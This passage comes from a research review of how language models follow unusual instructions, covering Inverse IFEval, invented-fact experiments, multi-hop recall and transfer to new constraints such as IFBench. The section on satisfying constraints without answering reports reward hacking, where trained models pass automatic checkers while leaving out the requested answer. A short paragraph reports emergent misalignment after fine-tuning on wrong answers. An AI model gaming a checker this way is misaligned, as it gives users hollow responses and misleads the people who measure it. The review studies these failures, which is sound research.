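Thinking helped most when the model had to give wrong answers deliberately, where it could use the extra text to plan which five questions to get wrong. The Thinking version did much worse on faulty questions. Perhaps it searched harder for an answer that didn't exist, though the scores alone can't show this.

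The two Qwen versions also had different post-training, so thinking may not be the only cause of the gaps. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 allows a better comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. It scored highest in both languages with thinking on. When the model determined whether to think, it scored lower in Chinese than with thinking off.

The original version of *Inverse IFEval* attributes the benefit to the model's chance to reflect on preferences it acquired in fine-tuning. The later version adds that the model can plan its response and check a draft against the instruction. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

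Models that scored high on ordinary instructions did not always score high on unusual ones. In a comparison of 13 models, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval but last on Inverse IFEval (it is 15th in the accompanying text, which must be a mistake or refer to a longer list). The Thinking version ranked 10th on IFEval and 8th on Inverse IFEval. Claude 4 Opus rose from 5th to 3rd with thinking but fell from 7th to 10th without it. A model that answers without thinking first can evidently meet word counts and similar demands but still be poor at breaking conventions.

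### Results for newer models

ByteDance has continued to use the benchmark, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists it among the tests for the Seed2.0 models. On the *Seed2.0* results page, Google's Gemini 3 Flash leads with 80.9, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 79.6 and Seed2.0 Pro with 78.9. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 72.3.

These scores suggest that the best models have improved slowly, since o3-high already averaged about 76 across the two languages in 2025. ByteDance's own models improved much more, from about 65 for Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 78.9. ByteDance helped build the benchmark, so it may have given these instructions particular attention in training. All of the models now have successors. The results page has no separate scores for deliberately wrong answers.

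### Habit or trained honesty

A model that declines to state a falsehood may be doing what its developers intended. GPT-OSS-120B's results are consistent with this. In English, only GPT-5 did better on unconventional formatting, so GPT-OSS-120B doesn't seem unusually bound by habit in general. Yet when instructed to give deliberately wrong answers, it scored 33 in English and 14 in Chinese.

Reading the failed responses could settle why models fail these instructions. A refusal would suggest trained honesty, while a plain correct answer would suggest habit or a missed instruction. Inverse IFEval's scores don't separate refusals from plain correct answers.

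In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems and then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned replies, meaning harmful or otherwise troubling ones, rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, which gives developers a reason to be careful about such training. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. Training alone can therefore make a model's written answers contradict its knowledge, measured here by how it ranks answers.

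Training models to give wrong answers on request would not necessarily be harmful, because a user who asks for a wrong answer and gets one has not been deceived. When the same researchers taught Qwen single false facts, they removed the instruction to assert the falsehood from the training data, so the model learned to state it without being asked. A model could learn to distinguish between giving a wrong answer on request and giving one unasked.

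Honesty also poorly explains many of the other failures. Leaving comments out of code or putting ten fitness tips in a single block of text misleads nobody. In Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model almost always chose a wrong option on request, while the smallest rarely did. The models share a post-training recipe, so a difference in honesty training is unlikely to explain the gap.

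Another objection is that nobody needs a model that can get exactly five questions wrong. Inverse IFEval accepts that its instructions may have no practical use, and compares them to IQ tests, whose puzzles are also unlike daily life. But the comparison is justified only if the scores predict something else, such as how well a model handles rare requests that people do make, and the benchmark's results don't establish this. Some of the instructions are already useful. A programmer may want code without comments, a teacher writing an exam needs plausible wrong answers, and anyone checking a document needs to know what it claims, even where it is mistaken.

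## Models trained on invented facts

Tests on existing models don't show what those models learned in training. If a model correctly says whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, it may have worked this out from his birth date, or the answer may have appeared in its training data. If it answers incorrectly, it may never have learned the date properly. Researchers can remove both doubts by inventing people, training a model on facts about them, and then testing separately whether it can recall a fact and whether it can use that fact.

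### Reciting a fact without being able to recall it

*Physics of Language Models* uses biographies of 100,000 invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program turned these details into six sentences, choosing the wording of each from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms. The city of work depends on the employer, but the other details are independent of one another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this independence as a reason to use such data, because a model can't work out a fact by reasoning and has to recall it.

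Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had been trained on the same kinds of questions and on biographies containing every answer, but not on any questions about the people in the test.

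When trained on one biography per person, the models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, although they had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. When trained on five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe that read its activations just after a person's name could identify the employer about 2% of the time. The probe succeeded only immediately before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences, such as those giving the birth date and university. When the model was trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the name appeared.

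So a model can recite a text and still fail a direct question about it, even when the prompt adds no further instruction. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the models answered 86.6% of the test questions, even with one biography per person. Famous facts appear on the internet in many wordings, so large models probably store most of them in a usable form. Rare facts may be more like those in the single biographies, and harder for a model to use.

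### A birth date and an even month

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could use facts they had learned. They started with models trained on five shuffled biographies per person, which could state almost everyone's birth date. Such a model can state, for example, that Anya was born on October 2, 1996. They then asked whether Anya was born in an even month, which depends on the same fact. The correct answer is yes, because October is the tenth month.

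The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions like this about up to 50,000 people and tested them on 50,000 others. In one version, the model answered at once ("Yes"). In another, it could first write down the relevant fact ("October. Yes"), having been trained on answers with and without that step.

| Question | People in the training questions | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
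|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even birth month? | 25,000 | 50.0% | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the "luckier" major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li summarise the birth-month result as a failure even after 25,000 examples, which is too strong for a score of 86.4%. Suppose the model really uses the month for a share *u* of the people and guesses for the rest. Then

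accuracy = u + (1 − u) ÷ 2, so u = 2 × accuracy − 1

and *u* rises from 52% with 10,000 people to 73% with 25,000 and 91% with 50,000. The model did learn to go from a name to an even or odd month in one step. The surprising part is how much practice it needed for a rule that covers only 12 months.

The models failed more clearly on questions about majors. Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary "luckiness" score, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music, and the model had to learn these scores from the questions. With the same number of people in training, the model reached 99.6% accuracy when it wrote down both majors first, so it had learned the scores. Larger models trained on 2.5 million examples still barely beat guessing when they answered immediately.

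Training models to write the fact down did little to improve their answers when they didn't write it down. It raised the birth-month score from 75.9% to 80.3% with 10,000 people, and the score for majors from 53.9% to 55.0% with 50,000.

When the model did write the month first, most of its remaining errors came from writing the wrong month. With 10,000 people it wrote the right one 91.0% of the time. If it then always judged a correct month correctly and guessed after a wrong one, it would score

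91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5%

which is close to the actual 94.2%. This is what one would expect if the trouble lies in working on a fact that the model has recalled but not written, although the models in KCIF often failed even when they could reason first.

The main experiments used a model with about 124 million parameters, and the larger models used as checks were only 5.5 times that size. Allen-Zhu and Li relied mostly on examples from GPT-4 and Llama 3 as evidence that scale would not help. GPT-4 could state the birth dates of a set of celebrities 99% of the time. Yet without written steps, it correctly identified which of two was born earlier in only 71.1% of cases for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from the shorter period. But birth dates within a single decade are also closer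 together, so knowing roughly when each person lived helps less.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The same kind of model scored close to zero on questions that gave facts about a person and asked for the name, such as "Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton?" This was true even when the question listed everything about the person and asked only for a first name. More data and larger models made no difference. The models succeeded only if the biographies had mentioned some of the facts before the name.

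Written steps help less here, because the model needs the name before it can write anything useful. GPT-4 worked around this when reciting the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recited the verse with the new number. Sentences in novels aren't numbered, and GPT-4 could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time.

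In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness by fine-tuning existing models on invented celebrities. One training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description and the model had to supply the name, the right name was no more likely than a random word.

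Allen-Zhu and Li call this a fundamental limitation of models that learn text from left to right. Later work supports the link to training but suggests that developers can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also got much better results on reversed questions by training models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

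A reversed question is still a direct question, so a model that fails it lacks knowledge in that direction and has not ignored any instruction. A model that knows the capital of Australia may not be able to name the country whose capital is Canberra, so researchers who build a wrapper around the reversed question need to check that question too.

### Using one recalled fact to find another

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether models can chain two facts. They invented 693 chains. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to get from Russ to Hay (the "bridge") and then from Hay to Showing. Each step is called a "hop".

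They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts in every chain. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-step question, with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the other 243 chains. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the test when they wrote the bridge down, but scored no better than chance when they answered immediately. The two open models assigned the right city about the same probability as a city from another chain.

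Two attempts to fix this by changing the model's internal processing failed. In one, the researchers trained the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, so that the model would reach them in the right order. In the other, they trained the activations to represent the bridge between the facts. Llama 3 8B did better, immediately combining some of the facts, when both had appeared in the same training document or were stated in the prompt.

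It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. After learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, for example, it had to give the release year of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If the errors were independent, it should have answered roughly

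0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%

of the two-step questions. It answered about 20%. The averages hide differences between the sets, but a shortfall of over 40 points is far too large to put down to the difficulty of the separate steps.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the model stores the bridge in a form that lets it state the bridge but not use it to look up another fact. Shi (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* by fine-tuning three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asking questions such as who the head of state of that person's country was. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time and knew 86 to 91% of the second facts. Multiplying these rates gives at least 83%, but the models correctly answered only 30% of the questions that needed both facts.

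The same models answered 51 to 54% of these questions when they could use the original facts from their pretraining. Facts from fine-tuning are evidently harder to use than facts from pretraining, so experiments with invented facts overstate how hard it is for models to use ordinary knowledge.

Shi then took the activations that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name and inserted them at the words that describe the bridge ("the country she is a citizen of"). On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. The models could take the second step, but ordinary fine-tuning had not given them the right input for it. They had learned to answer "Japan", but in the relevant layers, their activations at the description of the bridge still mostly resembled those for the old country.

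A change to the training loss had a larger effect:

loss = ordinary loss + 3 × (distance from the new country's activations + drift for other people)

The added terms pull the description of the bridge towards the new country and leave that description unchanged for everyone else. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their own facts. But the training descriptions are worded much like the test questions, so the gain might be smaller for questions that refer to the country less directly.

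### Where the likeness to a wrapped question ends

An instruction to print the capital of Australia backwards has a similar structure. The model has to get from Australia to Canberra and then from Canberra to "arrebnaC", and if it answers at once, "Canberra" never appears in the text. In both cases, the model could have trouble if it stores the fact only in a form suited to stating it.

However, the second step in the chain about Russ is another fact, which the model can get only from its weights. In the wrapped question, the second step is an operation that the prompt names and that the model was trained to perform on other words. The even-month question falls in between, because the prompt gives the rule but the model must supply the fact that October is month ten. Some wrappers, such as translating the question, involve no chain.

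It matters a great deal whether the facts are in the prompt or the weights. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large open models on chains of facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with reasoning switched off. In one condition, the models had to rely on memory, and the researchers kept only chains in which a model knew every fact. In the other, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains.

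| Steps in the chain | Facts in memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not given | at least 94% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% (Kimi) |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

These figures are for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The same models still failed some questions when the material was in the prompt. Given a list of the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, they could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. Small models have trouble even with a few short sentences. In the 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did modestly better than guessing, and lost most of that advantage once 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

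A wrapped question combines the two conditions, because the fact is in the weights and the instruction is in the prompt. The closest match is a set of sums in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right when a string of filler numbers followed the question.

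Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini. The models could usually perform an operation on facts they had just recalled, but had far more trouble using the result to recall another fact. Two-step recall is therefore probably a harder test than a simple wrapped question, at least for strong models. However, addition is especially well practised, so these results don't show that models would do as well at reversing a recalled word.

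### How far the limit has moved

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao's test for 2026 was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder test was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (82, so lead). Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

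On Greenblatt's larger set of chained questions, progress from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro was uneven. On two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 31%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. On three-step questions, GPT-4 scored 3.9% and Opus 4 scored 7%, both far below Gemini 3 Pro. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

Scores on real facts can overstate this ability, because a model may have seen the start and end of a chain in the same text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could connect the actor with the United States without working out the year. They left out questions if the two names might have appeared together in training text. Greenblatt reduced the problem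 by joining unrelated facts through numbers, and chose questions for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Familiarity still affected scores. When he kept only facts he thought were better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

The four-step result is out of date for the strongest models. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some four- or five-step questions, including some that depended on fairly obscure facts, without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as the pretrained model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture.

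One such change is to run the same layers several times before the model produces a word. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the longest chain a model could solve grew with every repetition. After ten repetitions, it reached 25 steps, the longest in the test. This fits the idea that the number of operations a network can perform in sequence limits how much it can do with a recalled fact.

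Other current models are well behind GPT-6 Astra. Large open models tested in October 2026 scored 37 to 64% on two facts from memory. For models like these, or smaller ones, the added difficulty of working on a recalled fact remains a plausible cause of failure when they have to answer immediately.

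## Transfer of instruction following to new tasks, wordings and constraints

A model may also know an answer but fail to follow an instruction about it because the instruction is unfamiliar. Nobody can train a model on every instruction people will give it, so instruction tuning is useful only if it also improves responses to instructions outside the training data, an effect researchers call transfer.

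How well a model follows an unfamiliar instruction may depend on what is new about it. If the model's training covered translation and summaries, sorting complaints by topic would be a new task. A translation request could use new wording or add a new type of constraint, such as using no word twice. The subject or language could also be new. In each case, the model might also fail because it lacks the knowledge or skill to respond well, even if the instruction were familiar.

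### New tasks

In early studies, instruction-tuned models did much better than untuned ones on tasks they had not been trained on. FLAN and T0 were each tuned on just under 40 tasks in 2021 and tested on others. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) collected over 1,600 tasks, trained a model called Tk-Instruct on 756 of them and tested it on 119 others. OpenAI also reported in 2022 that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. The evidence for this was examples rather than benchmark scores, and GPT-3 could already do some of these things with careful prompting.

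In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested whether such gains require a model to learn from the instructions at all. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the *Super-NaturalInstructions* tasks, but cut the task definition down to a list of the possible labels for classification tasks and removed it for tasks that required free text. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models that had the full definitions.

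In another experiment, the researchers kept the definitions but trained the model with examples that had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, correct examples gave slightly better results.

These experiments don't show that the models ignored instructions. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, each prompt still contained two correct examples from which a model could work out the task, and when they used misleading examples, they kept the definition. Misleading examples in the test prompts also lowered every model's scores, so the models did use the examples.

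Their guessing baseline is stronger evidence that much of the gain came from learning the format. On classification tasks, the untuned model gave one of the permitted labels only 27% of the time and was right about 13% of the time. After training on just one item per task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and was right 43% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the permitted labels (42.6%). Training on 200 items per task raised accuracy to 52%, and learning the format cannot fully explain this further gain of 9 points.

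Format errors can also hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34% on the classification tasks, below the guessing baseline, but 51% when Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted label.

Training on more varied instructions may make models rely more on the content of the instructions. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 instructions, lost about 10 points on free-text tasks when Kung and Peng removed the definitions from the test prompts. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained with human feedback, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

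Artificial tasks can separate instruction following from factual knowledge. In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) trained a model to decide whether strings of characters matched a pattern, which served as the instruction. The model reached 90% accuracy on 65.6% of new patterns, but on only 11 to 24% of patterns that differed more from those in training. These failures can't be due to missing facts, but they could be due to difficulty with the operation itself. The model had more trouble with patterns that required tracking many steps.

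Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models on instructions to replace one piece of a string with another. They varied the number of different instructions and the number of examples of each. The models could follow new instructions once they had trained on enough different ones, even with very few examples of each. This suggests that varied instructions can help a model learn a general rule, at least for one simple family of tasks.

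### Misleading instructions for models and people

A model that does the usual task when told to do another may not be following the instruction, but people might do the same. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave the same prompts to four models and about 500 people. Each prompt contained a passage and a sentence. The usual task with such material is entailment, which means judging whether the sentence follows from the passage.

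The misleading prompts set a task other than judging entailment, and the right answer was always the opposite of the entailment answer. For example, one passage states that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The task is to say whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The right answer is yes, but the sentence does not follow from the passage, so a "no" suggests that the respondent judged entailment instead.

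People mostly did the task in the prompt, but T0++ and Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters each, often judged entailment instead. GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently. When one prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, GPT-4's answers matched entailment every time. T0's training left out entailment tasks, so practice on them can't explain its behaviour. But each misleading instruction came with only five examples.

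When the instruction was irrelevant, people and models behaved alike. In one prompt, the only text between the passage and the sentence was a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. People's answers still matched entailment 79% of the time, compared with 67 to 83% for the models. It is reasonable to do the obvious task when an instruction makes no sense, so this behavior doesn't show that a model fails to read instructions.

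Webson and colleagues checked that people could do the other tasks, but don't describe checking this for the models. A model that couldn't judge whether two texts had the same meaning might therefore have judged whether one entailed the other instead.

### New wordings of a known task

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested how sensitive models are to the wording of instructions. They collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing and compared them with instructions from the models' training data, using the same questions from MMLU and 14 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

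| Model | Accuracy with familiar wordings | Accuracy with new wordings | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The average loss in these results is 3.8 points. The accompanying text gives larger figures, including 6.9 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, and does not explain the difference. The losses were also uneven. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but Alpaca 7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories. Sun and colleagues suggest that the new MMLU instructions lowered scores only slightly because they resembled the familiar ones, and the model's internal activations for the two sets were indeed closer together. The performance gap did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million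 to 11 billion parameters.

In another test, on seven datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Both instructions asked for the same kind of output, such as a category, so the familiar wording may have prompted the right format while the question itself revealed the task. This fits the idea that models learn surface cues, but it is weaker evidence that the model misunderstood the new instructions.

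Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, tested surface cues by adding phrases that should change nothing, such as "without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "text" with words that were common in FLAN's training instructions. The 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 scored 53.1% on MMLU with the standard instruction. Its score fell by about 1 point when the added phrase used "answers" and by 35 points when it used "questions".

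That leaves a score of 18%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model probably often failed to give a valid option, so the loss is not evidence that it forgot the answers. A phrase like "without generating irrelevant questions" is odd, but it shouldn't stop a model from choosing an option. The 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 lost far less than the two larger models, although all three had trained on FLAN's instructions.

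More recent models are less sensitive, but not completely reliable. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. Three reworded the prompt, three added a compatible demand, and three changed a detail such as the required number of words. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts. It satisfied the original and all three rewordings for 90.4% of the prompts, and all ten versions for 78.4%.

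A drop of this kind doesn't prove that wording matters. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing any version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten with a probability of

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%

and all four in the rewording test 85% of the time. Its actual scores are higher, so its failures tended to fall on the same prompts. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% on the original prompts to 22.2% on all ten versions.

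Dong and colleagues also found that raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed. The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several responses and reject the unsuitable ones, which suggests that the models could often follow the instruction but did not do so reliably.

### New types of constraint

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can train on all of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models can follow other constraints. It has 58 new types, such as including an exact number of numerals or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and 300 prompts based on real users' requests. Many models that scored above 80% on IFEval did much worse on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored below 50%.

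Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap between scores on the two tests reflects both novelty and difficulty. For example, a model may correctly interpret an instruction to make every fifth word French but miscount the words.

Their training experiment is better evidence about transfer. They combined ordinary requests with one or more constraints from IFEval and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. A program checked whether the model satisfied each constraint, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model.

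| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, with constraint types from training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, with new constraint types | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench constraints on counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The training clearly carried over to new constraints. It may have done so by improving shared skills, since Pyatkin and colleagues chose the training constraints partly to teach copying, counting and formatting. When they left a whole category of constraints out of training, scores on IFEval fell most if the category was length or keywords, and hardly changed if it was capital letters.

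Transfer was also imperfect within a single type of constraint. In one comparison, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on separate ranges like this gave lower scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

One result suggests that answering a question and satisfying a constraint can be difficult to do at the same time. After similar training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 45.9% of IFBench's constraints when it had to do both at once, but 71.7% when it had to rewrite an existing answer to comply. A model that started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B did worse when rewriting (50.0%) than when doing both at once (55.8%), so the difficulty may depend on the model's earlier training.

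Repeated attempts also raised scores on IFEval, as they did on *Inverse IFEval*. In *VerIF* (2025), two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored over 20% higher when they had to succeed only once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make these occasional successes more frequent.

### Satisfying the constraint without answering

A checker that tests only the constraint can reward a useless response. In one prompt from the study by Pyatkin and colleagues, the task was to find the most profitable price cut at a flower shop, using a set of required keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted sections. The trained model only repeated the keywords in bold. Adding a reward model that scored the whole response restored most of the lost quality on AlpacaEval 2, but the IFBench score was then only 30.

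Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in current models. They gave frontier models IFBench's requests with and without the constraints, and had three other models rate how well each response answered the request. Every model they compared answered well without the constraints and worse with them. The drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it responded only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the IFBench check but scored 2.00 for quality.

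Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a strange constraint can make a good answer harder to write. But a model can usually answer a question and still include five numbers. Here the model seems to have known the answer and understood the constraint, yet left the answer out.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*,

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | y, x) × P(y | x).

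The first factor on the right measures whether the response satisfies the constraints. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made only the request. The checker rewards only the first. Rewarding the second directly made matters worse, because a small Qwen model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict.

Their method, CALIF, sets limits instead. Before training, the model writes one response with the constraints and one without, and the researchers calculate the likelihood of each given the request alone. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between these two values, and nothing if it is above the higher one. The researchers compared CALIF with ordinary training on the checker's reward in five setups, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

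| Average or total over five setups | Before training | Checker's reward only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench constraint score | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality of the answer, from 1 to 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Improvements in 45 comparisons on broader tests | – | 14 | 40 |

The last row shows transfer to three tests in which graders judge many kinds of instruction. Training on the checker's reward alone helped with new checkable constraints but usually did not improve broader instruction following. CALIF satisfied fewer of IFBench's constraints than that training did, but transferred better to the three tests. The larger gain on IFBench was therefore a partly misleading measure of broader instruction following.

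### Training on less checkable constraints

Many instructions, such as to write in a particular style, are hard to check automatically. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained a small classifier to judge whether responses follow them. The classifier learned from pairs of responses that the language model itself wrote, one with the constraint in the prompt and one without. The researchers assumed that only the first response satisfied the constraint, and human judgements largely agreed.

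They then used the classifier, together with programs for the checkable constraints, as the reward in reinforcement learning. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's score rose by 6.1 points to 63.5 on AgentIF, which tests instructions for AI agents, and by 7.3 points to 28.7 on MultiChallenge, which uses multi-turn conversations. Its score on a writing test fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

The eight models that Ren and colleagues trained gained an average of 2.8 points on AgentIF and 3.6 on MultiChallenge, compared with 10.1 on IFEval, whose constraints were closer to those in training. Some of the transfer may not come from better instruction following, because training also included over 6,000 maths and science problems. The paper's title overstates how little the method needs, since GPT-4o wrote the constraints.

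### Scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since 2025. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broader index of ability. In late November, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was only slightly higher than the top score in May, at 83.3% for Grok 4.3.

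These scores measure only whether responses meet the constraints. A model that sacrifices the answer to meet them may rank above one that prioritizes the answer, so the low Claude scores don't necessarily mean that those models are worse at following whole requests. IFBench's constraints have also been public since 2025, so developers may have trained on them, and a high score is no longer clear evidence of transfer to unfamiliar constraints.

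### New languages and subjects

Instruction following carries over only partly to other languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests checkable instructions in 14 Indian languages, using some prompts that match English ones. Models followed even simple rules less well than in English, though Hindi came close. They usually followed instructions about structure but had more trouble including required keywords. The gap was smaller for larger models and for models that could reason before answering. A model that writes poor Tamil might fail to include a Tamil keyword even if it understood the instruction, so these gaps reflect both weaker language skills and weaker instruction following.

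Transfer to new subjects seems to depend on the variety of the training data. In *Only-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton found that models transferred to unseen instructions only when the training data covered sufficiently different subject areas. More variety within a few areas was not enough. Specialist models also performed better when trained on data from outside their speciality. GENIES tests transfer between domains in models that judge responses instead of writing them.

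### Which studies checked what the models knew

None of these studies first checked which questions a model knew the answer to and then counted failures only on those. Some made a rougher check by using the same questions or requests with and without the new element.

| Study | What was new | Check on knowledge or ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kung and Peng | Task | None, though the guessing baseline isolates format |
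| Finlayson and colleagues | Pattern to match | No facts needed |
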